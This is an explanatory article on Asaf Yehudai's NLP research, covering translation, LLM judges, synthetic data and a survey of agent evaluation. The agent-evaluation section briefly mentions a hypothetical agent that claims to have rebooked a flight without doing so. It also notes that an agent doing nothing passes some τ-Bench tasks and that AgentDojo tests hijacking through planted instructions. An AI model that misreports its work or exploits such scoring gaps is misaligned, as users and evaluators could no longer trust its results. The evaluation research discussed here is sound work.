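# Asaf Yehudai: research at the Hebrew University and IBM, and the path to evaluating AI agents

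## Affiliations, collaborators and early research at the Hebrew University

Asaf Yehudai is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with programs that read, write and translate human language. Since 2021, Yehudai has published under affiliations with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and IBM Research, on subjects ranging from machine translation to the evaluation of AI agents.

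A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. It works one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is a common way to fit a general model to a particular job because it costs far less than training from scratch.

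Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule is hard to write when a task has many right answers rather than one, as translation and summarization do. Researchers can instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. This is cheap, but they then have to check whether the judge is reliable.

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task, such as searching a website, reading the results and filling in a form. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and it can be hard to tell which is responsible for the result.

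### The publication record

Yehudai's earliest paper, *Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts* (Lazar, Saret and colleagues, 2021), dates from September 2021 and lists Yehudai under the Hebrew University alone. The first paper with IBM colleagues, *Conversational Search with Mixed-Initiative* (Mass, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), appeared as a preprint that December and at a workshop in 2022. It lists Yehudai under IBM Research AI in Haifa, with an IBM e-mail address. Two translation papers, from October 2022 and February 2023, list only the university. Yehudai's university and IBM work therefore ran in parallel almost from the start.

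Yehudai seems to have kept ties to both the university and IBM. In 2026 Yehudai published work on LLM judges with the university's Omri Abend and a survey of agent evaluation with IBM's Michal Shmueli-Scheuer. Yehudai's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists membership in the groups IBM, IBM Research and nlphuji, whose name includes the university's usual abbreviation, HUJI.

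An affiliation line doesn't show whether someone is a student or an employee, or works full-time or a few days a week. Neither the early papers nor the profile gives a job title, a starting date at IBM, a doctoral supervisor or the date of a degree. Abend's page at the Hebrew University lists three joint papers with Yehudai but no students, and co-authorship alone does not establish supervision. The interns whom IBM Research (2025) presents for its Israeli laboratory include two later co-authors, Gili Lior and Omri Uzan, but not Yehudai, whose role remains unclear.

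The first IBM paper is applied research on search. When a user types a vague query, the system has to choose a clarifying question from a fixed pool. Mass and colleagues first retrieved passages that might answer the query, assuming these would indicate what the user could mean. They used the passages to find candidate questions, which two fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, then re-ranked. The share of suitable questions among the top 30 rose from 0.706 to 0.791 on a public web-search dataset and from 0.294 to 0.551 on logs from an internal customer-support site.

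### Collaborators

The page *Asaf Yehudai* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, counts his joint papers but leaves out work that appeared elsewhere. The ML Anthology page *Yehudai, Asaf* adds three papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The page *Asaf Yehudai* on dblp, an index of computer science publications, adds a study from the cognitive science conference CogSci on how LLMs match concepts across domains. The table combines the three sources.

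| Collaborator | Side | ACL Anthology | Elsewhere | Subjects of the joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omri Abend | University | 3 | 1 | Translation, LLM judges, concepts in LLMs |
| Gabriel Stanovsky | University | 3 | 1 | Akkadian, translation, concepts in LLMs |
| Leshem Choshen | University | 4 | 1 | Translation, synthetic data, model merging, LLM judges, a benchmark for tables |
| Yosi Mass | IBM | 3 | 2 | Search, intent detection, synthetic data, long documents, model merging |
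| Boaz Carmeli | IBM | 2 | 2 | Intent detection, synthetic data, long documents, model merging |
| Ariel Gera | IBM | 4 | 1 | LLM judges, instruction following, values in LLMs, tables, retrieval |
| Elron Bandel | IBM | 2 | 0 | Text classification, tables |
| Lilach Eden | IBM | 3 | 0 | LLM judges, agent evaluation |
| Michal Shmueli-Scheuer | IBM | 3 | 0 | Tables, agent evaluation |

Abend is an associate professor of computer science and cognitive science who studies how to represent meaning computationally and how children acquire language. Stanovsky builds language models for questions from other disciplines, including archaeology and law. At IBM, Shmueli-Scheuer is a Distinguished Engineer for AI benchmarking and evaluation, according to IBM's *Michal Shmueli-Scheuer*, and a speaker's note on Meetup describes Bandel as leading projects on how to test language models.

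Of the three university collaborators, only Choshen also appears on Yehudai's papers with the IBM researchers in the table. The IBM collaborators change with the subject. Mass and Carmeli appear mostly on the papers about search and training data, while Gera, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer first appear in the Anthology's list in 2025 and 2026, when evaluation becomes the main subject.

### Reinforcement learning for translation

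A translation model also produces one token at a time. In ordinary training it receives a source sentence and the opening words of a human translation (the reference), and the training algorithm raises the probability of the reference's next token. Readers care about whole sentences, however, and so do the usual scores. The standard one was BLEU, which takes the words, word pairs, triples and runs of four in the machine's output and counts what share of each also occurs in the reference. Writing p₁ to p₄ for those shares,

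BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty that drops below 1 only when the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the boy ran home very quickly" and the machine writes "fast" for the last word. The shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, their product is 1/3, and the score is 76. A faultless translation has lost 24 points to a synonym. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of this but not all.

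BLEU scores change in jumps as words change, so ordinary training cannot optimise them directly. Reinforcement learning optimises them by having the model produce some translations, scoring these with a program, and updating the model to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted that this actually happened. The method can reward only what the model produces. Choshen and colleagues put common practice at 1 to 20 samples per step and 1 to 100 passes through the data. If the right word at some point in a sentence has probability 0.001 and a plausible wrong one has 0.6, the chance of drawing the right word even once in 20 samples is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, while the wrong word appears about 12 times. At the top of both ranges, with 2,000 draws, the right word appears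 twice on average and the wrong one 1,200 times. If the wrong word still earns a little reward because the rest of the sentence is good, training mostly strengthens the mistake. This calculation gives the right idea of the scale, but it is somewhat too pessimistic, since a model shares its parameters across sentences and can apply what it learns about a word in one place to another.

Their simulations supported it. With a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the correct token became the most probable after 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most probable. If it had started below fourth, its probability had barely changed after a million updates. In a real German-to-English system, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, but giving every translation the same reward, regardless of quality, raised it almost as much, to 30.72.

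Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed this in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. In their setting, a constant reward brought almost no improvement, while a real one gained up to 6.7 BLEU points when the model had to adapt to a new kind of text. The gain was only about half a point when the model had already trained on the same data. They also moved low-ranked tokens up by making the sampling more exploratory. The reward therefore matters when the model still has something to learn from it, and the most pessimistic reading of the 2019 results looks wrong.

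*Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) does not cite that reply. The team, which included three of the four original critics, started from their diagnosis and looked for its cause. A translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, whereas a player has only a handful of possible moves in the Atari games where reinforcement learning had done well. If the number of choices was the obstacle, reducing it should help.

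They tested this on translation into English from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish, with between 208,000 and 284,000 training pairs per language, which is little by the standards of the field. For each source sentence the model proposed eight translations u, and training pushed up the average BLEU of the eight, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

Σ BLEU(u) · P(u) / Σ P(u)

They mixed this with the ordinary training objective, which got a weight of 0.3.

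Yehudai and colleagues first shrank the English vocabulary to 1,000 tokens, so that the model had to spell out most words in pieces. In a second intervention, they left the vocabulary unchanged and altered the model's last layer, which holds one list of numbers for each token. The better a token's list matches the network's internal state, the more probable the token. If two words have identical lists, rewarding one shifts the internal state in a way that favours the other just as much, so the model effectively has one fewer choice. The researchers took the lists from BERT, hoping that words with similar uses would already have similar lists there, and kept them fixed during training so that they would stay similar.

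Results on a toy problem suggested the idea was sound. They copied each of 10 possible actions 400 times, to make 4,000, and compared networks that started with identical lists for all copies of an action with networks that did not. The networks with identical lists learned faster, and freezing those lists helped further, even though the lists contained no information about which action earned a reward. Networks with frozen random lists did not learn at all.

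The BLEU scores before and after reinforcement learning were these:

| Setting | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary | 25.07 → 25.67 | 15.16 → 15.33 | 16.67 → 16.90 | 12.76 → 12.98 |
| 1,000-token vocabulary | 21.83 → 23.23 | 13.79 → 14.62 | 14.63 → 15.73 | 10.37 → 11.96 |
| BERT's vocabulary, ordinary last layer | 22.38 → 23.19 | 15.81 → 15.81 | 17.31 → 17.31 | 12.60 → 12.66 |
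| BERT's vocabulary and frozen BERT lists | 23.46 → 24.71 | 16.59 → 17.37 | 18.14 → 18.30 | 14.15 → 14.55 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by about 1.2 points on average with the small vocabulary and 0.3 with the large one. This supports the hypothesis, but the small-vocabulary model still scored lower after training than the large-vocabulary model in all four languages. It also started from a lower score, which may have left it more room to improve.

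The figure of 1.5 BLEU points compares the final scores in the last two rows. BERT's lists had already added about 1.1 points before any reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning itself rose from 0.2 points to 0.65, a threefold increase in the predicted direction, but that increase accounts for less than a third of the 1.5 points. German is another kind of exception, because there the plain large-vocabulary model beat the new method, 25.67 to 24.71. Yehudai and colleagues suspected that BERT's vocabulary suited German less well than one built jointly from the two languages.

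When they compared pairs of words using BERT's lists, inflected forms such as "box" and "boxes" were clearly distinct from random pairs, but synonyms looked much like random pairs. This complicates the explanation, because the frozen layer was probably generalising mostly over something other than synonyms.

This experiment already had a measurement problem, because BLEU was both the reward and the score. A gain in BLEU showed that the optimisation worked, which was what the experiment was about, but did not show whether the translations got better. So the team also had two professional translators rate 100 translations per language from 0 to 100 for how well they kept the meaning of the reference. The new method scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in every language, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The new method also scored higher on an automatic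 measure of similarity in meaning, which gives credit for synonyms.

### Coreference in translation systems

The second study is about measurement from the beginning. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, and translators often have to work out which ones do. Take "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small." In French, the word for suitcase is feminine and the word for trophy is masculine, so translating "it" as "elle" means the suitcase was too small, while "il" means the trophy was. Choosing the wrong pronoun barely changes the BLEU score because it is only one short word.

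Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023) used this quirk of grammar as a test in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*. One program aligns the words of the English sentence with those of the translation, and another identifies the grammatical gender of each noun and of the pronoun. If the pronoun agrees with "suitcase" and not with "trophy", the translation system has in effect put "it" and "suitcase" in one cluster. The researchers can then compare that cluster with the output of coreference resolvers, which are programs trained specifically for this task in English. The method requires no annotated French or reference translations, and it works for any language that marks gender in this way and has the two supporting programs.

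They tested open-source systems and the commercial services of Google and Microsoft, translating from English into Arabic, French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Spanish. The score was the share of sentences in which the pronoun agreed in gender with the noun it should refer to. The hardest of the three benchmarks, Wino-X, covers only German, French and Russian, and contains only sentences in which the two candidate nouns differ in gender. The best translation system averaged 46.2% on Wino-X, and the best resolver scored 60.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On WinoMT, whose sentences involve two people and a "he" or "she", the best translation system averaged 70.5% across the six languages, while the resolvers scored between 76.6% and 83.7%.

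On the third benchmark, BUG, the order was reversed, with Google's system scoring 91.9% in Arabic and the best resolver 74.6%. The team found the reason by checking 50 of the sentences in Hebrew and French translation. In 45 of the Hebrew translations and 33 of the French, there was no second noun of a different gender, so a system could hardly fail. They therefore treat the score as an upper bound on a system's ability. That description fits Wino-X less well. About 31% of one system's French translations used a neutral word like "cela", which the test counts as a failure even if the system had linked the right words, so some of the gap on Wino-X must come from neutral wording rather than from linking the wrong words.

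The two helper programs also make mistakes, so native speakers checked 750 of the automatic readings and agreed with more than 90% of them. That error rate is too small to explain a 14-point gap.

Yehudai and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap. They fine-tuned a small system, Opus-MT, on sentences that contained coreference, and in some versions also put tags around the English words that referred to the same thing. With the tags, its Wino-X score rose from 37.4 to 44.1 in German and from 35.3 to 42.6 in French, but only from 43.6 to 45.5 in Russian. General translation quality held steady. The tags beat fine-tuning alone in 13 of 18 comparisons, so marking coreference explicitly usually helped more than relying on examples alone. Even so, Opus-MT stayed well behind the resolvers on Wino-X. All of these systems are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest,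 but the procedure could still be useful.

Deciding what to count as success was also difficult in the other university papers of these years. Lazar and colleagues trained a model to restore damaged Akkadian clay tablets. Its first five guesses included the missing token 89% of the time, but a gap often has several plausible fillings, so they also asked specialists to assess its suggestions. In 2024 Bar Iluz, Yanai Elazar, Yehudai and Stanovsky tested methods that strip gender information from a model's internal representations, and found that the effect on bias in its translations depended heavily on design choices and the target language. The same year, in the CogSci paper, Yehudai, Taelin Karidi and colleagues studied how LLMs match things across unrelated domains, such as a nurse with a colour or an elephant with a sport, and reported human-like patterns in the answers.

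## Experiments on synthetic training data and automated judging

Much of Yehudai's early work at IBM was about training models from very few examples. *QAID* (2023), written with several IBM colleagues, describes a method for intent detection, or working out what a user wants. The method treats each request as a question and the name of each possible intent as a candidate answer. FastFit, a Python package that Yehudai and Elron Bandel released in 2024, does similar classification when many categories have similar meanings. It trained models 3 to 20 times faster than existing packages.

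### Genie

Some tasks need thousands of training examples. One is answering questions from a document, where a model has to write several sentences and keep to the document's content. Human-written examples are scarce because someone has to read the document and write a long answer. In *Genie*, Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the examples instead.

To collect passages, the team crawled Wikipedia, removed headers, footers and sidebars, and split each page into the sections listed in its table of contents. They then gave an LLM four passages, each with a question and answer, followed by a new passage. The model continued the pattern by writing a question and answer for the new passage. The team used Falcon-40B and Llama-2-70B, both from 2023, and always took the most probable next token, which tends to keep answers close to the passage.

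The last step was filtering. A simple program removed examples that lacked a question or an answer, had fewer than ten words, or ran to more than 1.5 times the length of the passage. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then checked whether the answer followed from the passage. Finally, a reward model scored the answer. Reward models learn from people's choices between answers to score the kind they prefer more highly. The team dropped examples that scored below 0.5, which left about 300,000, including a set of summaries.

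The paper's subtitle claims "human parity", and part of the evidence is a small test. One annotator saw two questions about the same passage and had to pick the one a person had written. There were 100 pairs from each of three datasets. The annotator picked the synthetic question 72% of the time against questions from Reddit (the ELI5 dataset), 63% against Google searches (Natural Questions), and 49% against ASQA, a carefully annotated dataset. Guessing would give 50%, so the ASQA result is consistent with parity. But with 100 pairs the margin of error is about ten points in either direction, and another annotator might have identified the human questions more accurately. The 72% result also doesn't mean that the synthetic questions were better than the human ones. People type search queries and Reddit posts carelessly, so a tidy question may look more like what an annotator expects a person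 to write.

That test covered only the questions. For the answers, annotators reviewed 100 examples from before filtering and 100 from after:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Question is relevant to the passage | 67% | 92% |
| Question is clear | 63% | 67% |
| Answer addresses the question | 80% | 98% |
| Answer is faithful to the passage | 53% | 76% |
| Overall quality of the answer (out of 5) | 3.48 | 4.58 |

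The filters helped, but about a quarter of the answers that passed them still contained something the passage did not support. According to the annotators, these additions were often subtle, and some were true.

Yehudai and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on human and on synthetic data. They aimed for 10,000 examples from each dataset, although ASQA has only about 6,300. These are the scores of one model, Flan-xl, on ASQA's test questions:

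| Fine-tuning data | Overlap with human answer (ROUGE-L) | Reward model | Entailment model | Share of words from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 28.8 | 88.7 | 98.2 |
| Human (ASQA) | 31.4 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 67.5 |
| Synthetic (Natural Questions passages) | 28.2 | 80.3 | 75.5 | 79.3 |

Training on human data gave higher overlap with the reference answers, while synthetic data gave better scores on the other measures. Two of those measures come from the same models that had filtered the synthetic data, so some of that advantage was built into the method. The measure in the last column is more independent and also favors synthetic data, which makes the gain in faithfulness easier to believe. However, a model can score well on it just by copying, as Flan-xl did before fine-tuning.

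On ELI5, synthetic data matched or beat the human data throughout. On news summaries, it scored 28.6 on overlap, below both the 33.3 for human data and the 30.2 for the model without fine-tuning. For the models of 2023, synthetic data could replace noisy human data and came fairly close to careful human data, but fell short of parity with it.

Gupta, Nandwani, Yehudai and colleagues published S3FT in 2025. The method fine-tunes a model on its own answers wherever an automatic judge marks them correct. It roughly halved the performance loss that ordinary fine-tuning caused on other benchmarks, from as much as 4.4 points to 2.5. Like Genie, it depends on such a judge to select good examples.

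### Ranking systems with judges

Genie's filters evaluated one example at a time. Researchers also use automated judges to decide which of several systems is best, and a judge that evaluates individual examples well can still be bad at comparing systems.

Suppose system A gives the better answer on 55 of 100 prompts and system B on the other 45. A judge that gets a random 20% of the comparisons wrong gives A 53 wins on average (44 of the 55, plus 9 of the 45 by mistake), so A still ranks first. A second judge gets only 10% wrong, but every mistake favours B. It gives A 45 wins and B 55, so it ranks B first even though it is more accurate on individual comparisons.

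*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), an IBM study with Yehudai as the last author, tested how well judges rank systems. In the study, 48 judges scored the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts, producing about 1.5 million scores. Eight judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten LLMs, each used with four different judging prompts. Depending on the prompt, the LLM gave a score from 0 to 100, chose a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", answered yes or no to whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), or compared the response with one from GPT-4.

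Each system then had 500 scores from each judge, and the team had to reduce them to one number. They tried the mean, the median and the share of wins against other systems. They also tried the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a strength s and chooses the strengths that best fit the observed wins, assuming that

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

They compared the resulting order with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

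τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with the verbal labels, reached 0.83, which means it ordered about nine in ten pairs the same way the voters did. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.82, level with GPT-4o. These are 2024 models, and each score comes from the prompt and averaging method that worked best for that judge, so the scores somewhat overstate the judges' typical performance. The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM.

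Gera and colleagues also examined the judges' errors and found that some judges were more decisive than people. Where voters preferred one system to another 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer the same system more than 90% of the time. The team described this with a one-parameter curve. When the parameter, α, is 1, the judge's win rates match the voters', and when it is 2, a win rate of 80% among voters corresponds to about 90% from the judge. Decisiveness can be useful because a wider gap between two systems takes fewer prompts to detect.

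The other trait, bias, is the average difference between a given system's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people, after correcting for decisiveness. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th and which had a median rank of 38 among the judges. A few judges favoured answers from their own underlying model, but not consistently.

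More decisive judges ranked systems better (a correlation of 0.55 with tau), and judges whose bias varied more from system to system ranked them worse (−0.56). The first correlation may simply reflect noise, because random mistakes pull win rates towards 50% and make a judge look indecisive.

One weakness of the study is that the voters and the judges saw different prompts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided this by giving five recent judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had a human vote. One of the hypotheses they fixed in advance was that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

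| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the same order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 21 |

Guessing would get 18 pairs right on average, so GPT-6 Luna's ranking was almost useless for predicting the voters' ranking. Han and Kim point out that the verdicts of the cheap judges at the top are closer to the taste of Arena voters, who may themselves be wrong, so the result doesn't show that these judges are better than Opus. With only nine systems, swapping a few pairs also changes tau a lot.

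People who have no human votes often check one judge's result against a judge from another company. In this experiment, a second judge helped only when one of the two was bad. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs that had a clear human winner and made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so using both added nothing. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left only 8 of the 23 pairs with a conclusion. Without human votes, a user can't tell which case applies.

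Judges can also change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 11% to 22% of the results in Han and Kim's data. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges of computer code were sensitive to answer order, variable names and misleading comments.

### Choosing an anchor

The number of judgments needed to compare every pair of systems grows quickly as systems are added. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, which at 750 prompts each takes 173,250 judgments. Many benchmarks therefore compare every model with a single anchor model, which takes about a tenth as many judgments. The anchor is often very strong or very weak, but Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that both are poor choices.

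In a hypothetical example, models A, B and C each answer ten prompts, and A is the best and C the worst. Against a weak anchor, all three win on every prompt, so their win rates are all 100% and don't separate them. Against a middling anchor, A wins on eight prompts, B on five and C on two, so the win rates are 80%, 50% and 20%, and the order is clear. Against a very strong anchor, all three would score 0%, which again wouldn't separate them.

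Even with the middling anchor, many comparisons don't help to separate the models. A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts on it. A and B differ on three prompts, B and C on three, and A and C on six, so 12 of the 30 cases are useful, or 40%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this share the anchor's informativeness.

They tried all 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, with five judges. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts. Its informativeness was 45%, the lowest of the 22, while o3 Mini had the highest, at 61%. (The figure for o3 is above one third because the judges also distinguished clear losses from narrow ones.) With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a tau of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.96 for the ranking based on the mid-ranked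 Gemma 3 27B. Agreement was generally higher for anchors in the middle of the ranking than for those near the top or bottom. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and o3 is no longer near the top, but the argument doesn't depend on which model is strongest.

The choice of anchor changed the agreement with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to differ more than the best and worst of five judges, but the anchor clearly matters. The choice of anchor may also have affected the results of *JuStRank*, where comparing answers with those of a single GPT-4 model usually worked less well than asking for a score.

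A good anchor can't make a weak judge accurate. Even when the five judges compared all pairs, their rankings had a tau of only 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking, well below the best results in *JuStRank*. The 63 systems in that paper probably differed more in quality, which would make them easier to rank.

The team then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose A wins a share p of the prompts on which A and B get different verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two are equal, the number of such prompts must be about

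n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.55, this comes to 617 informative prompts. Only some prompts are informative, so the benchmark needs 617 / 0.61 = 1,012 prompts with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750, which is enough to detect a 60% to 40% advantage (251 to 341 prompts) but too few to separate two close competitors reliably. A statistical test that also uses the size of each win reduces the requirement at average informativeness from 1,143 to 930, still more than Arena-Hard-v2.0 has.

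Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, since this requires no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. For a full leaderboard, they suggest using a middling model as the anchor and doing a trial run first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors. A benchmark has to replace its anchor as models improve, because the anchor should be middling relative to the models being compared.

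### Instructions and tables

Automated judging is easier when each question is narrow. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,523 real requests from Chatbot Arena users and used GPT-4o to break each one into separate requirements. A request for a 100-word explanation of computer science for a high-school student contains two, the length and the audience. A judge then decides, yes or no, whether a response meets each one. A response that suits the audience but is the wrong length gets a "soft" score of 0.5, the share of requirements met, and a "strict" score of 0, because it did not meet them all.

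Lior and colleagues tested 14 models, and the best, DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, had a strict score of about 0.7. Because it was also the judge, they repeated the evaluation on 500 requests with three other judges, all of which also ranked it first. Strict scores fell as the number of requirements rose, while soft scores stayed level. Lior and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of meeting several requirements at once, but the same pattern would appear even if added requirements made each one no harder to meet. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently, will meet all of three 73% of the time and all of eight 43%.

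Length was the hardest kind of requirement. Some of these failures could be judging errors, because an LLM judge may miscount words. The team suggest checking such requirements in future with programs, which can count words exactly.

In 2026, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, including Yehudai, published ToRR, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of questions about tables and presents the same table in several formats. Even the strong models they tested gave inconsistent results when only the format changed, and no format was consistently best. They found that testing with several prompts can improve a score's reliability as much as adding more questions does.

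### Values and questionnaires

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used psychological questionnaires to study seven models, the newest from 2025. They started from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle. Neighbours such as tradition and conformity tend to go together, while opposites such as power and universalism conflict. The researchers gave each model a short description of a person with one dominant value, beginning, for example, "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". The model then filled in a questionnaire about values and others about charity, helping, personality and everyday behaviour. The experiments covered more than 5 million questions.

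The models' answers reproduced the circle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human data, they scored between 0.77 and 0.88 with the most successful mix of simulated people. In that mix, 53% of the answers came from the model when it was given no description of a value, to represent people with no dominant value. The links between values and reported behaviour matched the human pattern less well. The average correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 across models and was weakest for the questionnaire on helping others.

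This is good evidence that one or two sentences about a value can shift a model's answers on many other subjects in a human-like direction. That could help in testing a survey before giving it to people. The human data also come largely from questionnaires, so the comparison is reasonable, though limited.

It is much weaker evidence about behaviour. A model that reports giving to charity has not given anything, and even in the charity game, where the player divides money, the model has nothing to lose. The models' training data probably also includes a good deal about Schwartz's theory, so they could be reproducing the answers expected of a person with a given value. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal psychology.

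The behaviour score also compares only the pattern of the correlations between values and behaviour, not their strength. If every correlation were four times as strong in the model as in people, for example −0.8 instead of −0.2 between valuing power and giving to charity, the model would still get a perfect score. Such exaggeration seems quite likely when the prompt tells the model which value matters most. To find out whether such a prompt changes what a model does, researchers would have to give the model tools and a task with a real conflict between values, and record its actions.

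## What the survey of agent evaluation found

Yehudai's views on testing models that act, rather than fill in questionnaires, appear most fully in a survey written with seven colleagues at IBM and Yale. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) posted *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* as a preprint in March 2025. The revised version, *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2026), appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a companion volume to the main computational linguistics conference.

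Both versions present the work as the first comprehensive survey of its subject, which was a reasonable claim for the preprint. In August 2025, however, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), of the software company SAP, presented *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, which covers many of the same topics. The 2026 version could therefore have qualified the word "first".

For the survey, Yehudai and colleagues searched the literature by keyword, followed citations in both directions, and consulted specialists, including the creators of leading benchmarks. They did not run any agents themselves. Their search probably missed little, though benchmark creators may be less critical of their own benchmarks than others would be.

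### Why agents need different tests

An ordinary benchmark for language models scores text, but an agent can write a good reply without doing the job correctly. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Friday. The agent may say the flight is now on Friday without changing the booking, or it may change the booking but charge the wrong card. Someone has to check the airline's records to find out.

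Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. In a static test, researchers show the agent a saved web page and ask for the next click. The next question starts from the correct page whatever the agent answered. In a dynamic test, the agent works in a live or simulated environment, where a wrong click leads to the wrong page. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would score 95% on the static test. If each task took 20 steps and a single mistake ruined it, the same agent would finish 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its tasks. Real agents can often catch and undo a mistake, so they should do better than this, but a static test can't measure that ability either.

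*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that agent evaluation differs fundamentally from model evaluation, partly because agents can cost so much more to run. The survey mostly adds breadth. It covers tests of four abilities (planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory), four kinds of agent (web, software, scientific and conversational), general-purpose agents, and the tools that developers use to monitor their own agents. Existing tests cover some of these areas much better than others. Tests of tool use have progressed from single calls, with every parameter supplied, to long tasks that use tools from real servers. Self-reflection, an agent's ability to correct itself after feedback, still has no standard benchmark.

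### Eight benchmarks compared

The 2026 version compares eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Data | Environment | Interface | Metric | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | Hybrid | Dynamic | Code | Unit tests | No |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | Hybrid | Dynamic | Code | End-to-end | No |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | Hybrid | Static | Graphical | Action match | No |
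| WebArena | Using websites | Hybrid | Dynamic | Graphical | Mix | No |
| PaperBench | Reproducing research | Hybrid | Dynamic | Code | End-to-end | No |
| τ-Bench | Customer service | Hybrid | Dynamic | Tools | State match | Yes |
| AppWorld | Everyday apps | Hybrid | Dynamic | Tools | State match | No |
| GAIA | Questions that need research | Human | Dynamic | Mix | Answer match | No |

"Hybrid" data combine human work with automatic collection or generation. An action match compares each click with a recorded one, while a state match checks whether the database ended in the correct state.

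Only τ-Bench has a "yes" for safety. Its agent serves simulated customers and must follow the company's rules. The "yes" is generous, because elsewhere in the survey Yehudai and colleagues criticise τ-Bench for overlooking policy violations. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a more basic fault, that τ-Bench counts empty responses as successes. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post on the same research. Such an agent can pass when, for example, the rules forbid what a customer wants, because the database should then stay unchanged.

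The safety column also depends on which benchmarks the survey team chose. All eight mainly test whether agents can do useful work. Mohammadi and colleagues list several safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which tests for harmful behaviour, and AgentDojo, which tests attempts to hijack an agent by planting instructions in what it reads. The table is therefore good evidence that popular capability tests do not measure safety, but not that researchers lacked safety tests.

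### Reliability over repeated runs

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. The survey's measure of this is pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task,

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

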